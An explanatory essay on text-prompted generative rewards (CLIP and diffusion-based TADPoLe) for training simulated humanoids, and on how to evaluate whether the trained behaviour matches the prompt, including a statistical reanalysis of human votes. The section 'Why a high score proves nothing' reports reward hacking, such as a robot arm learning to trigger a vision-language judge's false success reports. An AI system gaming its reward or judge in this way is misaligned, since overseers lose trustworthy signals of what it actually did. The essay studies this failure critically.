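# Evaluating whether generative-model rewards produce the behaviour a prompt intended

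## How a text prompt becomes a reward, and why the result is hard to check

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The agent learns about its task only through the reward, so anyone who wants a particular behaviour must find a reward that goes up when that behaviour occurs and, which is harder, only when it occurs.

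Engineers usually write the reward by hand, as a formula over quantities the simulator tracks, such as speeds, heights and joint angles. This works well enough for standing up, but kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position would each need a new formula, so researchers have looked for ways to specify the reward with a sentence instead. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) introduced VLM-RM, which scores images of the agent with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a caption match. In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) introduced TADPoLe, which takes the score from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. A reward computed from a pretrained image or video generator is a generative reward. Both groups reported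 humanoids that kneel on request, and both had to decide what would count as evidence of kneeling.

### A humanoid that should kneel

One example is a simulated humanoid trained with the prompt "a person kneeling". Luo and colleagues used a body with 21 joints from *dm_control* (2020), a suite of simulated control tasks. At each timestep, the agent reads 67 numbers that describe the body's position and motion, and outputs 21 numbers that drive the joints. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose those 21 numbers. At the start of training it is close to random, so the humanoid flops about on the floor.

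One recorded run of a policy in its environment, usually seen as a video, is a rollout. Luo and colleagues limited theirs to 300 timesteps and trained each humanoid policy for two million, which comes to somewhat under 7,000 rollouts. What training maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards along a rollout with later rewards discounted:

$$g=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value they use, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. Kneeling early and holding the pose gives a higher return than passing through a kneel on the way to the floor.

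Chance affects the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and the order in which the agent encounters its own experience. The random starting point of a training run is called its seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end in visibly different behaviour, so careful studies train with several seeds and report the spread. TADPoLe adds another source of chance because it draws fresh random noise every time it computes a reward, and Luo and colleagues list the resulting variation between runs among the method's limitations.

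After each action, the simulator can also render an image of the scene. The rewards described below use only this image and the prompt, not speed sensors, joint angles or contact forces.

### Similarity as reward

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector in the same space. Training on pictures with their captions pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, which is why such models are called contrastive. A contrastive reward is the similarity between the agent's frames and the prompt in a space of this kind, and the CLIP reward is the version computed with CLIP's own encoders. If $\mathbf g$ is the vector of the prompt and $\mathbf s$ the vector of the current frame, Rocamonde and colleagues set

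$$R_{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf s}{\|\mathbf g\|\,\|\mathbf s\|}$$

The reward is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the frame's vector. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The prompt's vector needs computing only once, so each reward takes one pass of a frame through the image encoder.

A frame's vector also carries much that has nothing to do with kneeling, such as the colour of the floor or the angle of the camera. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction. They add a baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", beside the goal prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling", draw the line $L$ through the two text vectors, and pull the frame's vector part of the way onto that line before comparing. With all vectors scaled to length one,

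$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}=1-\tfrac12\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s-\mathbf g\right\|^2$$

At $\alpha=0$ the reward reduces to cosine similarity, since $\|\mathbf s-\mathbf g\|^2 = 2-2\,\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf g$ for unit vectors. At $\alpha=1$ only movement along the line from "humanoid robot" to "humanoid robot kneeling" affects the reward. The paper's main humanoid results use $\alpha=0$.

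### Denoising as reward

A diffusion model does not output a score for how well an image matches a sentence, so TADPoLe has to compute one from something else the model does.

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to clean them. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon_0$ of the same size, and mixes the two. In the standard form, which *Active Generation for Image Classification* (2024) sets out, the mixture at noise level $k$ is

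$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon_0$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ rises. The scale typically has 1,000 levels, according to *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025). The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a caption, and has to predict $\epsilon_0$. As Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, note in describing this procedure, training leaves the caption out some of the time. One and the same network can then predict the noise with a caption or without one, and TADPoLe depends on the difference.

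The computation for one frame of the humanoid runs as follows. Render the frame that results from the latest action. Add a known noise $\epsilon_0$. Ask the frozen model (Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 1.3 billion parameters) for two predictions of that noise: $\hat\epsilon_u$ without any text, and $\hat\epsilon_c$ with the prompt "a person kneeling". The squared difference between them is the alignment term:

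$$r^{\text{align}}=\left\|\hat\epsilon_c-\hat\epsilon_u\right\|^2$$

Luo and colleagues describe the difference between the network's predictions with and without the caption as a mean squared error, averaged over the entries of the prediction. They want this difference to be large because the caption should change the prediction more when the noisy picture already resembles what the caption describes. Without a caption, the network only needs to move the noisy picture towards the nearest plausible clean one, whereas with the caption it moves towards pictures of kneeling people, provided that the blurred shapes partly resemble one. The caption therefore changes the prediction more for a half-visible figure with bent knees than for a body flat on its back.

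They offer this as a hypothesis, but a prompt might instead change the prediction most when the frame does not match it. Their own illustrations show something like this. When they had the model fully denoise frames of a simulated dog that had fallen over, with the prompt "a dog walking", it produced dogs that were standing or walking. The alignment term measures how far the prompt moved the prediction, not whether it moved it towards the actual frame.

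The second term is about that. Since $\epsilon_0$ is known, it is possible to check which of the two predictions came closer to it:

$$r^{\text{rec}}=\left\|\hat\epsilon_u-\epsilon_0\right\|^2-\left\|\hat\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0\right\|^2$$

This comparative reconstruction term is positive when the prompt helped the model reconstruct the actual frame and negative when it made the reconstruction less accurate. Luo and colleagues connect the term with naturalness, meaning whether a movement looks like that of a real person or animal. They reason that if the model reconstructs a frame accurately, the frame resembles its training images.

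The two terms are less separate than their names suggest. Write $d=\hat\epsilon_c-\hat\epsilon_u$ for the shift that the prompt causes and $e=\epsilon_0-\hat\epsilon_u$ for the shift that would have been exactly right. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$r^{\text{rec}}=2\,d\cdot e-r^{\text{align}}$$

So a large shift in a useless direction raises the alignment term and lowers the reconstruction term by the same amount. Whether the agent gains from such a frame depends on how the method weights the two terms.

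It weighs alignment far more heavily. The full denoising reward is

$$r_t=\mathrm{symlog}\!\left(2000\,r_t^{\text{align}}\right)+\mathrm{symlog}\!\left(200\,r_t^{\text{rec}}\right)$$

with $\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$, a function that *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced to compress large values while keeping their sign. Near zero it hardly changes a number; far from zero it behaves like a logarithm.

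In an invented example, a frame of the kneeling humanoid has an alignment error of 0.0005 and a reconstruction term of 0.0005. After weighting, these become 1 and 0.1, so the reward is $\ln 2+\ln 1.1\approx 0.69+0.10=0.79$. A second frame shows the humanoid on its back. The prompt barely alters the prediction, so the alignment error is only 0.0001. The reconstruction term is zero, and the reward is $\ln 1.2\approx 0.18$. Over 300 timesteps, ignoring discounting, the total reward is about 236 for kneeling and 55 for lying down. If the reconstruction term in the first frame were −0.0005 instead, meaning that the prompt had made the reconstruction worse, the reward would still be $\ln 2-\ln 1.1\approx 0.60$, about three quarters of its original value. The formula permits this result, whether or not real frames produce it.

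The weights can strongly affect the result, and they don't follow from the theory of diffusion models. Luo and colleagues chose 2000 and 200 after a light search over five settings, judged by how well the humanoid stood and walked under the suite's own hand-written rewards. The choice made little difference to standing, where every setting gave a return between 196 and 262 out of a possible 300, but a large difference to walking, where the chosen weights gave 226 and swapping them gave 2.7. Symlog mattered just as much for walking, since scaling the terms without it reduced the return to 4.6. The kneeling policy reused all these choices from tasks where they could be checked against hand-written rewards.

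### Why the noise must be middling

Whether the alignment term is meaningful also depends on how much noise the method adds. For the humanoid's poses, it draws the noise level at random between 400 and 500 on the scale of 1,000. Luo and colleagues justify this range by describing what goes wrong above and below it.

With little noise, the frame remains plainly visible. If it shows a kneeling figure, the network can restore it without the prompt, so the prompted and unprompted predictions differ little. The better the frame fits the prompt, the less the prompt changes the prediction, and the reward may even fall as the fit improves. With a great deal of noise, the frame is almost entirely obscured. Both predictions then fill in the rough layout of a picture, the prompt makes little difference, and a kneeling humanoid scores about the same as a sprawling one. At intermediate noise levels, enough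 of the figure remains for the prompt to guide the prediction, but too little for the network to restore the figure without it.

They checked this by plotting the reward against the noise level, once for a single image with a fitting and an unfitting prompt and once for a single prompt with a fitting and an unfitting image. The curves lie close together at both ends and separate in the middle. The check is sensible but small, and the best range of noise levels depends on the model. In their 2025 study of adapted video models, Luo and colleagues used levels from 500 to 700, and for robot-arm tasks settled on 700, at which a frame looks like pure noise to a person. They found such settings by taking one video of expert behaviour and one of poor behaviour and searching for values at which the reward scored the expert video higher, which requires someone to know already which video is the good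 one.

### From single frames to windows

A single frame can show that a person is kneeling, but not that they are walking. A picture of a person in mid-stride fits "a person walking" whether the person is moving forwards, backwards or not at all, so a reward that scores each frame separately cannot distinguish these cases. Video-TADPoLe, the extension that Luo and colleagues built for movement, replaces the image model with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model, and scores short windows of consecutive frames.

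The noise, the two predictions and the two terms are as before, except that one pass through the model now yields an alignment value and a reconstruction value for every frame in the window. Each frame belongs to several overlapping windows. With a window of four, it comes last in one, third in the next, then second, then first. Its reward is the average over all of them:

$$r_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathrm{symlog}\!\left(w_1\,r^{\text{align}}_{t,i}\right)+\mathrm{symlog}\!\left(w_2\,r^{\text{rec}}_{t,i}\right)\right)$$

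Here $n$ is the length of the window, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are again 2000 and 200, and $r_{t,i}$ is the frame's value at position $i$ in the window. The reward for an action therefore depends partly on the frames that follow it, since it measures how well the resulting frame fits as the beginning, middle and end of a stretch of walking. For $n=1$, the formula reduces to the one for single frames, with a video model in place of the image model.

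The noise level is higher, between 500 and 600. Each frame in a window receives its own noise, so a patch lost in one frame may survive in a neighbouring frame, and the model can copy it from there instead of relying on the prompt. More noise prevents this. Luo and colleagues tried windows of one, two, four and eight frames. With eight, the agents still learned a coherent motion and repeated it, but they performed consistently worse and their poses matched the text less well.

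Here, "denoising reward" means the kind TADPoLe uses. Diffusion Reward is a separate method with a similar name. It also trains policies on a score from a diffusion model, but it requires a video model trained on expert recordings of the task and takes no text prompt.

A generative model can also produce a video from the prompt for the agent to imitate. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *RLZero*, and in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) a real humanoid robot copies the generated person. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas by rewarding the agent for frames that resemble a generated video of the goal.

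### Why a high score proves nothing

Suppose the denoising reward for "a person kneeling" has climbed for two million steps and levelled off at a high value. Training appears to have gone well, but the humanoid may not be kneeling.

Standing can be checked without the diffusion model, because the suite supplies a ground-truth reward for it, a hand-written formula computed from the simulator's state. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this reward as favouring an upright torso, a high head and little effort. Walking also has a ground-truth reward, but *dm_control* lists only three tasks for its humanoid, stand, walk and run, with target speeds of 0, 1 and 10 metres per second. There is no formula for kneeling, and the standing formula would give a good kneel a low score because the head is too low.

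Somebody could write the missing formula, but they would first have to decide what the prompt leaves open. Rocamonde and colleagues' criterion for their human rater required both knees on the floor, no loss of balance and no kneeling in the air. The TADPoLe agent first learned to kneel on all fours, and by the end of training it knelt on one knee. Luo and colleagues describe the final pose as a success, and it is a natural reading of "a person kneeling", but it fails Rocamonde and colleagues' criterion.

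It is tempting to fall back on the training reward. The reward measures the fit between frame and prompt, the argument would go, and the fit is now excellent. But the optimiser pushes the score up whatever the score measures. Let $G$ stand for "the reward tracks what the prompt meant" and $H$ for "the trained policy scores high". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G\mid H)}{P(\text{not }G\mid H)}=\frac{P(H\mid G)}{P(H\mid \text{not }G)}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

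A competent learning algorithm makes $H$ likely in both cases, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A low final score shows that the search failed to find the behaviour that the reward scores highly, but not whether that behaviour is kneeling.

Optimising a flawed measure tends to widen the gap between the measure and its purpose. This is Goodhart's law, and in machine learning the result is called reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which trained policies against a proxy that imitated a fixed "gold" reward, itself a stand-in for human judgement. It tracked how far each policy moved from its starting point using KL divergence,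 a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As this distance grew, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell, a decline that the proxy score did not show.

In some robot-learning studies, the true score never rose at all. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task. The only reward was a success-or-failure verdict from a vision-language model, which reads images and text together. Over five seeds the reward climbed during training, but the simulator's own record of success, which the agent never received, showed no completed assemblies. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the part, and the policies learned to trigger those reports. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*,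 also report high perceived success without true success when the reward came from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which were among the strongest general-purpose models when the study ran. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that CLIP-style similarity scores were high even for behaviour paired with altered instructions that no longer described it. These studies tested other rewards and give no failure rate for TADPoLe. They do show that a reward can be high in practice without the intended behaviour, and each study needed evidence from outside the reward to detect this.

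Testing a reward on prompts that have a ground truth gives some evidence that it works, but it is doubtful how far that evidence extends to prompts without one. Luo and colleagues show that during training on "a person walking" the Video-TADPoLe reward rises together with the ground-truth reward for walking, but walking was one of the two tasks on which they had tuned the weights. Using the same CLIP model on the same body, Rocamonde and colleagues recorded a success rate of 100% for kneeling and 0% for standing with arms crossed, which they attributed to the model's inability to separate poses that look so alike. Success on the first prompt would therefore have misled a user about the second. Rocamonde and colleagues say independent monitoring will be "crucial" for agents trained on automated feedback.

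Researchers use three substitutes for the missing ground truth. Human votes are the most direct. People watch the rollouts and decide whether the behaviour fits the prompt, or which of two looks more natural. Luo and colleagues paid 25 participants to do this, while Rocamonde and colleagues relied on a single rater, who was a co-author. A vision-language judge reads the frames and the prompt and returns a verdict, a score or a preference. It is much cheaper than a panel, but it exposes the evaluation to the kind of error that misdirected the nut-assembling arm. Task metrics are numbers that a benchmark supplies, such as the return under the standing reward or the share of rollouts in which a robot arm opens the door. They are available only where someone has already written the check, which nobody has done for the kneeling humanoid.

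## What counts as doing what the prompt asked

Evaluators or participants must decide which behaviours qualify before votes or successes can be counted. Luo and colleagues treat the TADPoLe humanoid that ends up on one knee as a success. It would fail under the rule of Rocamonde and colleagues, which requires the agent to kneel on both knees for at least half the timesteps of a rollout. Luo and colleagues asked participants whether a video matched the prompt well enough and let them decide what "kneeling" meant.

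Earlier in training, the humanoid posed on all fours with both knees on the floor, which arguably satisfies the two-knee rule. If so, further training turned a pass into a fail under that rule, though Luo and colleagues present the change as progress. Their images of these stages show only the last frame of a rollout, so we can't tell from them whether either pose lasted for half of it. Ordinary English doesn't settle the matter either, since most people would call both poses kneeling, but a stricter usage reserves the word for two knees and calls the one-knee pose genuflecting.

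### Four properties that come apart

"Success" in this literature covers at least four properties. Text alignment is whether the behaviour matches the prompt. Naturalness is whether the movement looks lifelike, whatever the prompt. Task completion is whether the world reaches a predefined end state, such as a door standing open. Reliability is how often the behaviour recurs, either over many rollouts of one trained policy or over policies trained from different seeds.

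A humanoid can match its prompt and still move unnaturally. Luo and colleagues used a contrastive reward from ViCLIP, a model that compares short video clips with text, to train one to walk. The humanoid learned to take steps, but sideways and with a lopsided body. Most participants still judged that it matched "a person walking".

The reverse also happens. In *GROVE*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 30 people rate humanoid motions made for five instructions, such as "conduct the orchestra". Each person scored from 0 to 10 how well the motion fulfilled the instruction and, separately, how biologically plausible it looked. The paper calls the first score "task completion", but it measures text alignment as defined above. Motions from MoMask, a generator trained on human movements paired with text, averaged 6.7 for naturalness but only 3.6 for fulfilling the instruction. AnySkill, which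 trains a simulated body with a CLIP reward, averaged 5.9 for naturalness and 6.1 for fulfilling the instruction. The study used only five instructions, and AnySkill's motions had to obey simulated physics while MoMask's did not, which may account for some of the difference in naturalness.

A policy can complete a task without following its written instruction. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos, 2026) tested simulated robot arms that take a written instruction as input. On a benchmark where each scene allows only one trained goal, a policy succeeded in 84.6% of rollouts when given the right instruction in Greek, and in 82.6% when deliberately given the instruction for a different task. With the wrong instruction, the policy still pursued the scene's trained goal, and the simulator recorded a success when it reached that goal.

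Even a behaviour that completes the task and fits the words may not be what the person wanted. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, give the example of a robot that obeys an instruction to hand over a pair of scissors and holds the pointed end towards the person. They write $S_g$ for the set of states that satisfy the instruction, and $S_g^*\subset S_g$ for those that also respect common human preferences. The undesirable successes are the remainder,

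$$S_g^-=S_g\setminus S_g^*$$

A reward that gives 1 in every state of $S_g$ cannot distinguish the two parts. Sometimes the fault is in how the robot reached the final state. In another of their examples, a robot forces a cabinet door open and may damage the hinge without visible signs. The final frame would look fine, so a judge needs the whole rollout and perhaps the contact forces. According to *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots against written specifications, Kress-Gazit and colleagues have similarly criticised success rates for giving little information about how well the robot carried out the task or how it failed.

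A single video cannot show how reliably a policy does what the prompt asked. The humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues trained to stand with its hands on its hips met their criterion in 64 of 100 rollouts, so a viewer who saw only one rollout could judge the policy either a success or a failure. Those rollouts all came from one policy, which the researchers chose because it had the highest CLIP reward among the versions saved from four training runs, each with a different seed. The 100% success rate for kneeling also comes from the best of four runs, as ranked by CLIP reward, and does not show what the other three learned.

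Success rates can vary widely between training runs. Kirouane and colleagues trained the same policy three times on a ten-goal benchmark, changing only the seed, and its success rates with Greek instructions were 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2%. With English instructions, the three rates were within one percentage point of each other. On a ninety-task benchmark, the gap between the highest and lowest Greek rates was 2.4 points instead of 31.6, so much of the variation came from having only ten goals. A policy can also consistently do the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues used the ViCLIP reward to train a dog to walk, but it learned to hold one pose indefinitely.

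### What the written criteria add to the prompts

Rocamonde and colleagues wrote a criterion for each of their eight poses. These criteria gave the rater much more information than the prompts gave the reward model.

| Prompt, after "a humanoid robot" | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance, not kneeling in mid-air | 100% |
| "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated in the lotus position, knees on the floor and facing outwards, feet facing inwards | 100% |
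| "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor in side splits, legs stretched out | 100% |
| "standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing with both arms raised | 100% |
| "standing up with hands on hips" | Standing with both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Standing with arms crossed; hands that merely touch do not count | 0% |
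| "standing up on one leg" | One foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues' prompt for the splits specifies side splits, so their criterion only repeats the prompt. Luo and colleagues' prompt was "a person doing splits", so a humanoid in front splits would satisfy it but fail Rocamonde and colleagues' criterion. The difference in wording would explain this without any disagreement between raters. For kneeling, however, the requirement for two knees appears only in the criterion. The CLIP model never received that requirement, but the trained policy met it anyway.

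The criterion for the lotus position requires both knees to be on the floor, but its only detail about the feet is that they face inwards. In a full lotus, each foot rests on the opposite thigh. A rater who followed the details could therefore pass an ordinary cross-legged seat, while one who insisted on the words "lotus position", which the criterion also contains, could fail it. The criterion doesn't mention meditating. A humanoid with one knee off the floor would fail, though a participant in Luo and colleagues' study, where the prompt was "a person in lotus position", might well have accepted it.

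A success rate depends on where the evaluator draws the line between success and failure. For the hands-on-hips prompt, hands resting on the waist, a little above the base of the hips, are a borderline case, and hands on the chest are a definite failure. A looser criterion could only have raised the 64% success rate, but how much depends on what the failed rollouts looked like. Luo and colleagues also trained a humanoid with "a person standing with hands on hips", but they published no criterion for success, and therefore no success rate to compare with the 64%.

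How long the agent must hold the pose is another arbitrary choice. The rater labelled each 100-step rollout according to whether the agent had held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. Under the stated definition, 50 steps is a success, but according to the note beside the raw labels, only values above 50 are. The two definitions could give opposite results for a policy that typically holds its pose about half the time. Rocamonde and colleagues warn on their project page that numbers based on human labels "might be misleading", and they publish videos so that readers can judge for themselves.

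### What a short prompt leaves open

The prompt "a person walking" doesn't specify a speed, direction, duration or arm movement. The ground-truth reward sets a target speed, but as Luo and colleagues point out, an agent trained only on images and words has no access to such thresholds. A humanoid that walks at half the target speed does what the prompt describes but loses part of the return.

People routinely leave things out of instructions, and they leave out more as tasks grow. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 participants videos of 15 object-moving tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Xu and Wu broke each task into single manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked which of these parts the 750 instructions mentioned. For tasks with one manipulation, participants wrote 9.1 words on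 average and mentioned 95% of the parts. For tasks with three or more, they wrote 15.8 words and mentioned 74%. The share of parts they named explicitly, without relying on the listener to look at the scene, fell from 89% to 27%.

Xu and Wu then measured how much such omissions reduce a robot policy's success rate. When a single prompt spelled out every manipulation, the strongest of three policies succeeded in 38.0% of rollouts. The success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points when the prompt described the desired end state instead of the action, and by 15.2 points when it stated only an intention, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. So a policy can often infer the action when the prompt gives the result, but has much more trouble when it must infer the result too.

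These tasks involved objects and destinations, so the percentages don't carry over to poses. A more basic difference is that Xu and Wu could count what an instruction left out because the video established what the participant meant. There is no such video for "a person kneeling", so an evaluator has to reconstruct the intention from the same three words that the reward model received. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the reward will be misspecified if the text contains too little information about what the human wants, and for complex tasks they suggest a model that can discuss the task with the user.

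Someone has to interpret what the prompt leaves unclear, and the studies chose different people to do it. Rocamonde and colleagues had one of their own team judge by a written rule, Luo and colleagues used untrained strangers, and Cui and colleagues first calibrated their raters with reference examples. A written rule makes the verdict repeatable, but it fixes one person's interpretation. Untrained strangers come closer to what the words ordinarily mean, though two of them may interpret the prompt differently. Calibration brings raters into agreement, partly by teaching them the researchers' interpretation.

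### Changing a few words of the prompt

If a reward responds to the details of a prompt, changing a detail should change the behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested this with "a person standing", "a person standing with hands above head" and "a person standing with hands on hips". They saw a different hand position in each of the three resulting policies and took this as evidence that TADPoLe respects fine details of the wording. On the project page, they write more cautiously that the humanoid "endeavours" to hold its hands above its head and "seeks" to place them on its hips. With the hips prompt, the humanoid learned to stand by 1.5 million training steps and had its hands in place only by the end of training, at two million.

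The result is some evidence that at least part of the prompt after "standing" had an effect. But policies trained with TADPoLe can differ between runs with the same prompt, so three different poses from three runs are not surprising in themselves. The hands also have to be where the prompt specified, and the people who checked this knew which prompt belonged to which video. In a blind test, someone who matched three videos to three prompts at random would get all three right one time in six. With five seeds per prompt, randomly sorting the fifteen videos into three groups of five, one for each prompt, would be entirely correct about once in 757,000 tries. The blind test would also show how often the hands end up in the wrong place.

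The check also lacks a mismatched condition, which revealed the problem with the robot-arm benchmark. On their ten-goal benchmark, Kirouane and colleagues found that wrong instructions cut success to between 0.8% and 4.4%, depending on the seed, far below the rates with correct Greek instructions. This is good evidence that the words mattered there. An equivalent test for TADPoLe would have people judge each of the three humanoids against each of the three prompts. If the humanoid with its hands on its hips scored as well under "hands above head" as under its own prompt, the raters would be responding to the fact that it was standing, not to the position of its hands.

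The test also does not favour denoising rewards over the CLIP reward. Rocamonde and colleagues' agents raised their arms in every rollout and put their hands on their hips in most of them, so a CLIP reward can respond to this kind of detail too.

Luo and colleagues report another weakness, which varying the hand position would be unlikely to reveal. They write that for some prompts the agent may remain stationary because the reward depends more on matching the noun than on the details of the goal. A motionless dog matches the first two words of "a dog walking". It may also look natural, and it will do the same thing in every rollout, so it could score well on naturalness and reliability without walking. They suggest the emphasis on the noun as a possible cause but do not isolate it. A first test would be to compare the rewards for "a dog" and "a dog walking" on the same frames, some showing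 a standing dog and some a walking one.

### Whether a lenient verdict is the right one

A vague prompt may have many acceptable behaviours. If someone types "a person kneeling" and has no preference about the number of knees, the TADPoLe humanoid seems to do what they asked. The lenient verdict therefore seems correct in this case, and the two-knee rule seems mistaken, because it rejects a behaviour that the prompt allows. A stricter criterion is easier to apply consistently, but that does not make it a better account of what the words mean.

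It works less well as a general principle, because people often leave something unsaid when they expect the listener to know it. Nobody adds "forwards" to "a person walking" or "handle first" to a request for scissors. Whether the person who wrote the prompt would accept the video is a better test than whether the prompt forbade the behaviour. By that test, Rocamonde and colleagues' rater has some authority, because a co-author is close to the intention behind the prompts, although a co-author also has an interest in the result.

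Researchers also have to decide how lenient to be before they see the results, and apply the same standard to every method. If they settle what counts as kneeling only after watching their own agent, they may stretch the definition to fit whatever it learned and not do the same for a rival's agent. One remedy is to have raters judge the same rollouts twice, once under the loosest reasonable reading of the prompt and once under a strict one. If the same reward does better under both readings, the comparison does not depend on whether kneeling requires one knee or two.

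## Human votes on alignment and naturalness

Luo and colleagues recruited 25 participants through the online platform Prolific and gave them no training. Each participant watched one video for every combination of method and prompt and said whether it matched the prompt well enough. Every video showed the policy at the last step of training, so the researchers could not pick a better result from earlier in the run. For naturalness, participants had to choose the more natural video between one from TADPoLe and one from a contrastive reward.

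The study compared four methods on the poses. VLM-RM here means Luo and colleagues' reimplementation of the CLIP reward. LIV is another contrastive reward, computed with a CLIP-based model fine-tuned on videos of robot demonstrations. Text2Reward uses no images. Instead, a language model (GPT-3.5 in this study) takes the prompt and writes a reward function in code, which may use the simulator's sensor data. The table gives the share of participants who said the video matched, with the number of votes in brackets.

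| Prompt | VLM-RM | LIV | Text2Reward | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% (13) | 28% (7) | 4% (1) | 60% (15) |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% (16) | 88% (22) | 0% (0) | 84% (21) |
| "a person kneeling" | 48% (12) | 4% (1) | 0% (0) | 64% (16) |
| "a dog standing" | 16% (4) | 0% (0) | 40% (10) | 84% (21) |

### One vote between a tick and a cross

These percentages are in an appendix. In the main results, Luo and colleagues print a tick if more than half of the participants said yes and a cross if fewer did. VLM-RM gets a tick for the lotus position with 13 votes and a cross for kneeling with 12, so one vote separates a success from a failure in the main table. The ticks also don't show that LIV beat TADPoLe on the splits by one vote. Luo and colleagues published only the ticks for the two walking prompts, so readers can't check those margins.

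TADPoLe is the only method with four ticks, but two of them are weak. If exactly half the public would accept a video, a panel of 25 would split 16 to 9 or more unevenly in 23% of studies. TADPoLe's 16 votes for kneeling and 15 for the lotus position are therefore both compatible with an evenly divided public.

TADPoLe clearly beat VLM-RM only on the standing dog. The same people judged both videos, so a significance test depends on how many accepted one and rejected the other. Luo and colleagues published only vote totals, but the totals limit the possible p-values. On kneeling, the p-value is lowest if all 12 people who accepted the VLM-RM video also accepted TADPoLe's, and four more accepted only TADPoLe's. An exact two-sided sign test on those four people gives a p-value of $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$. The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 for the lotus position and 0.06 for the splits. For the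 standing dog, the p-value is below 0.001 however the answers overlapped. Over all four prompts, TADPoLe received 73 votes and VLM-RM received 45, and the dog accounts for 17 of the 28 votes between them.

The totals also show how far the participants agreed with one another. The usual measure is kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer about a video, and $P_e$ is what that chance would be if their answers had nothing to do with which video they saw. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all 16 videos $P_o$ is 0.71 and $P_e$ is 0.52, so kappa is 0.39. Much of that comes from videos that nearly everyone rejected, such as Text2Reward's attempts at the splits. For the six humanoid videos from VLM-RM and TADPoLe, kappa is 0.02.

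A low kappa does not mean that the participants were careless, because kappa is also low when the videos are about equally acceptable and there is little to agree on. Either way, knowing which of those six videos someone had watched would hardly help predict their answer.

### The naturalness preferences

On the goal poses, Luo and colleagues compared TADPoLe with VLM-RM. On the walking prompts, they compared Video-TADPoLe with the ViCLIP reward. Participants could not answer that the two videos looked equally natural. If they had no real preference, each vote would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as $k$ votes out of $n$ (with $k>n/2$) would be

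$$p=2\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

| Prompt | Preferred TADPoLe | Votes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 0.31 |
| "a person doing splits" | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 0.31 |
| "a person kneeling" | 70.8% | 17 of 24 | 0.06 |
| "a dog standing" | 87.5% | 21 of 24 | 0.0003 |
| "a person walking" | 84.0% | 21 of 25 | 0.0009 |
| "a dog walking" | 76.0% | 19 of 25 | 0.015 |

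The figure of 24 voters for the first four rows is inferred from the percentages. 62.5, 70.8 and 87.5 are all possible with 24 voters, but with 25 every percentage would be a multiple of four. Perhaps one person's answers were missing or unusable.

Luo and colleagues write that users "consistently" found TADPoLe's poses and motions more natural than VLM-RM's. The votes do consistently favour TADPoLe, but the margins for the lotus position and the splits could easily have arisen by chance, and the margin for kneeling is borderline. Running six tests also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, and only the standing dog and the walking person have p-values below the resulting 0.008.

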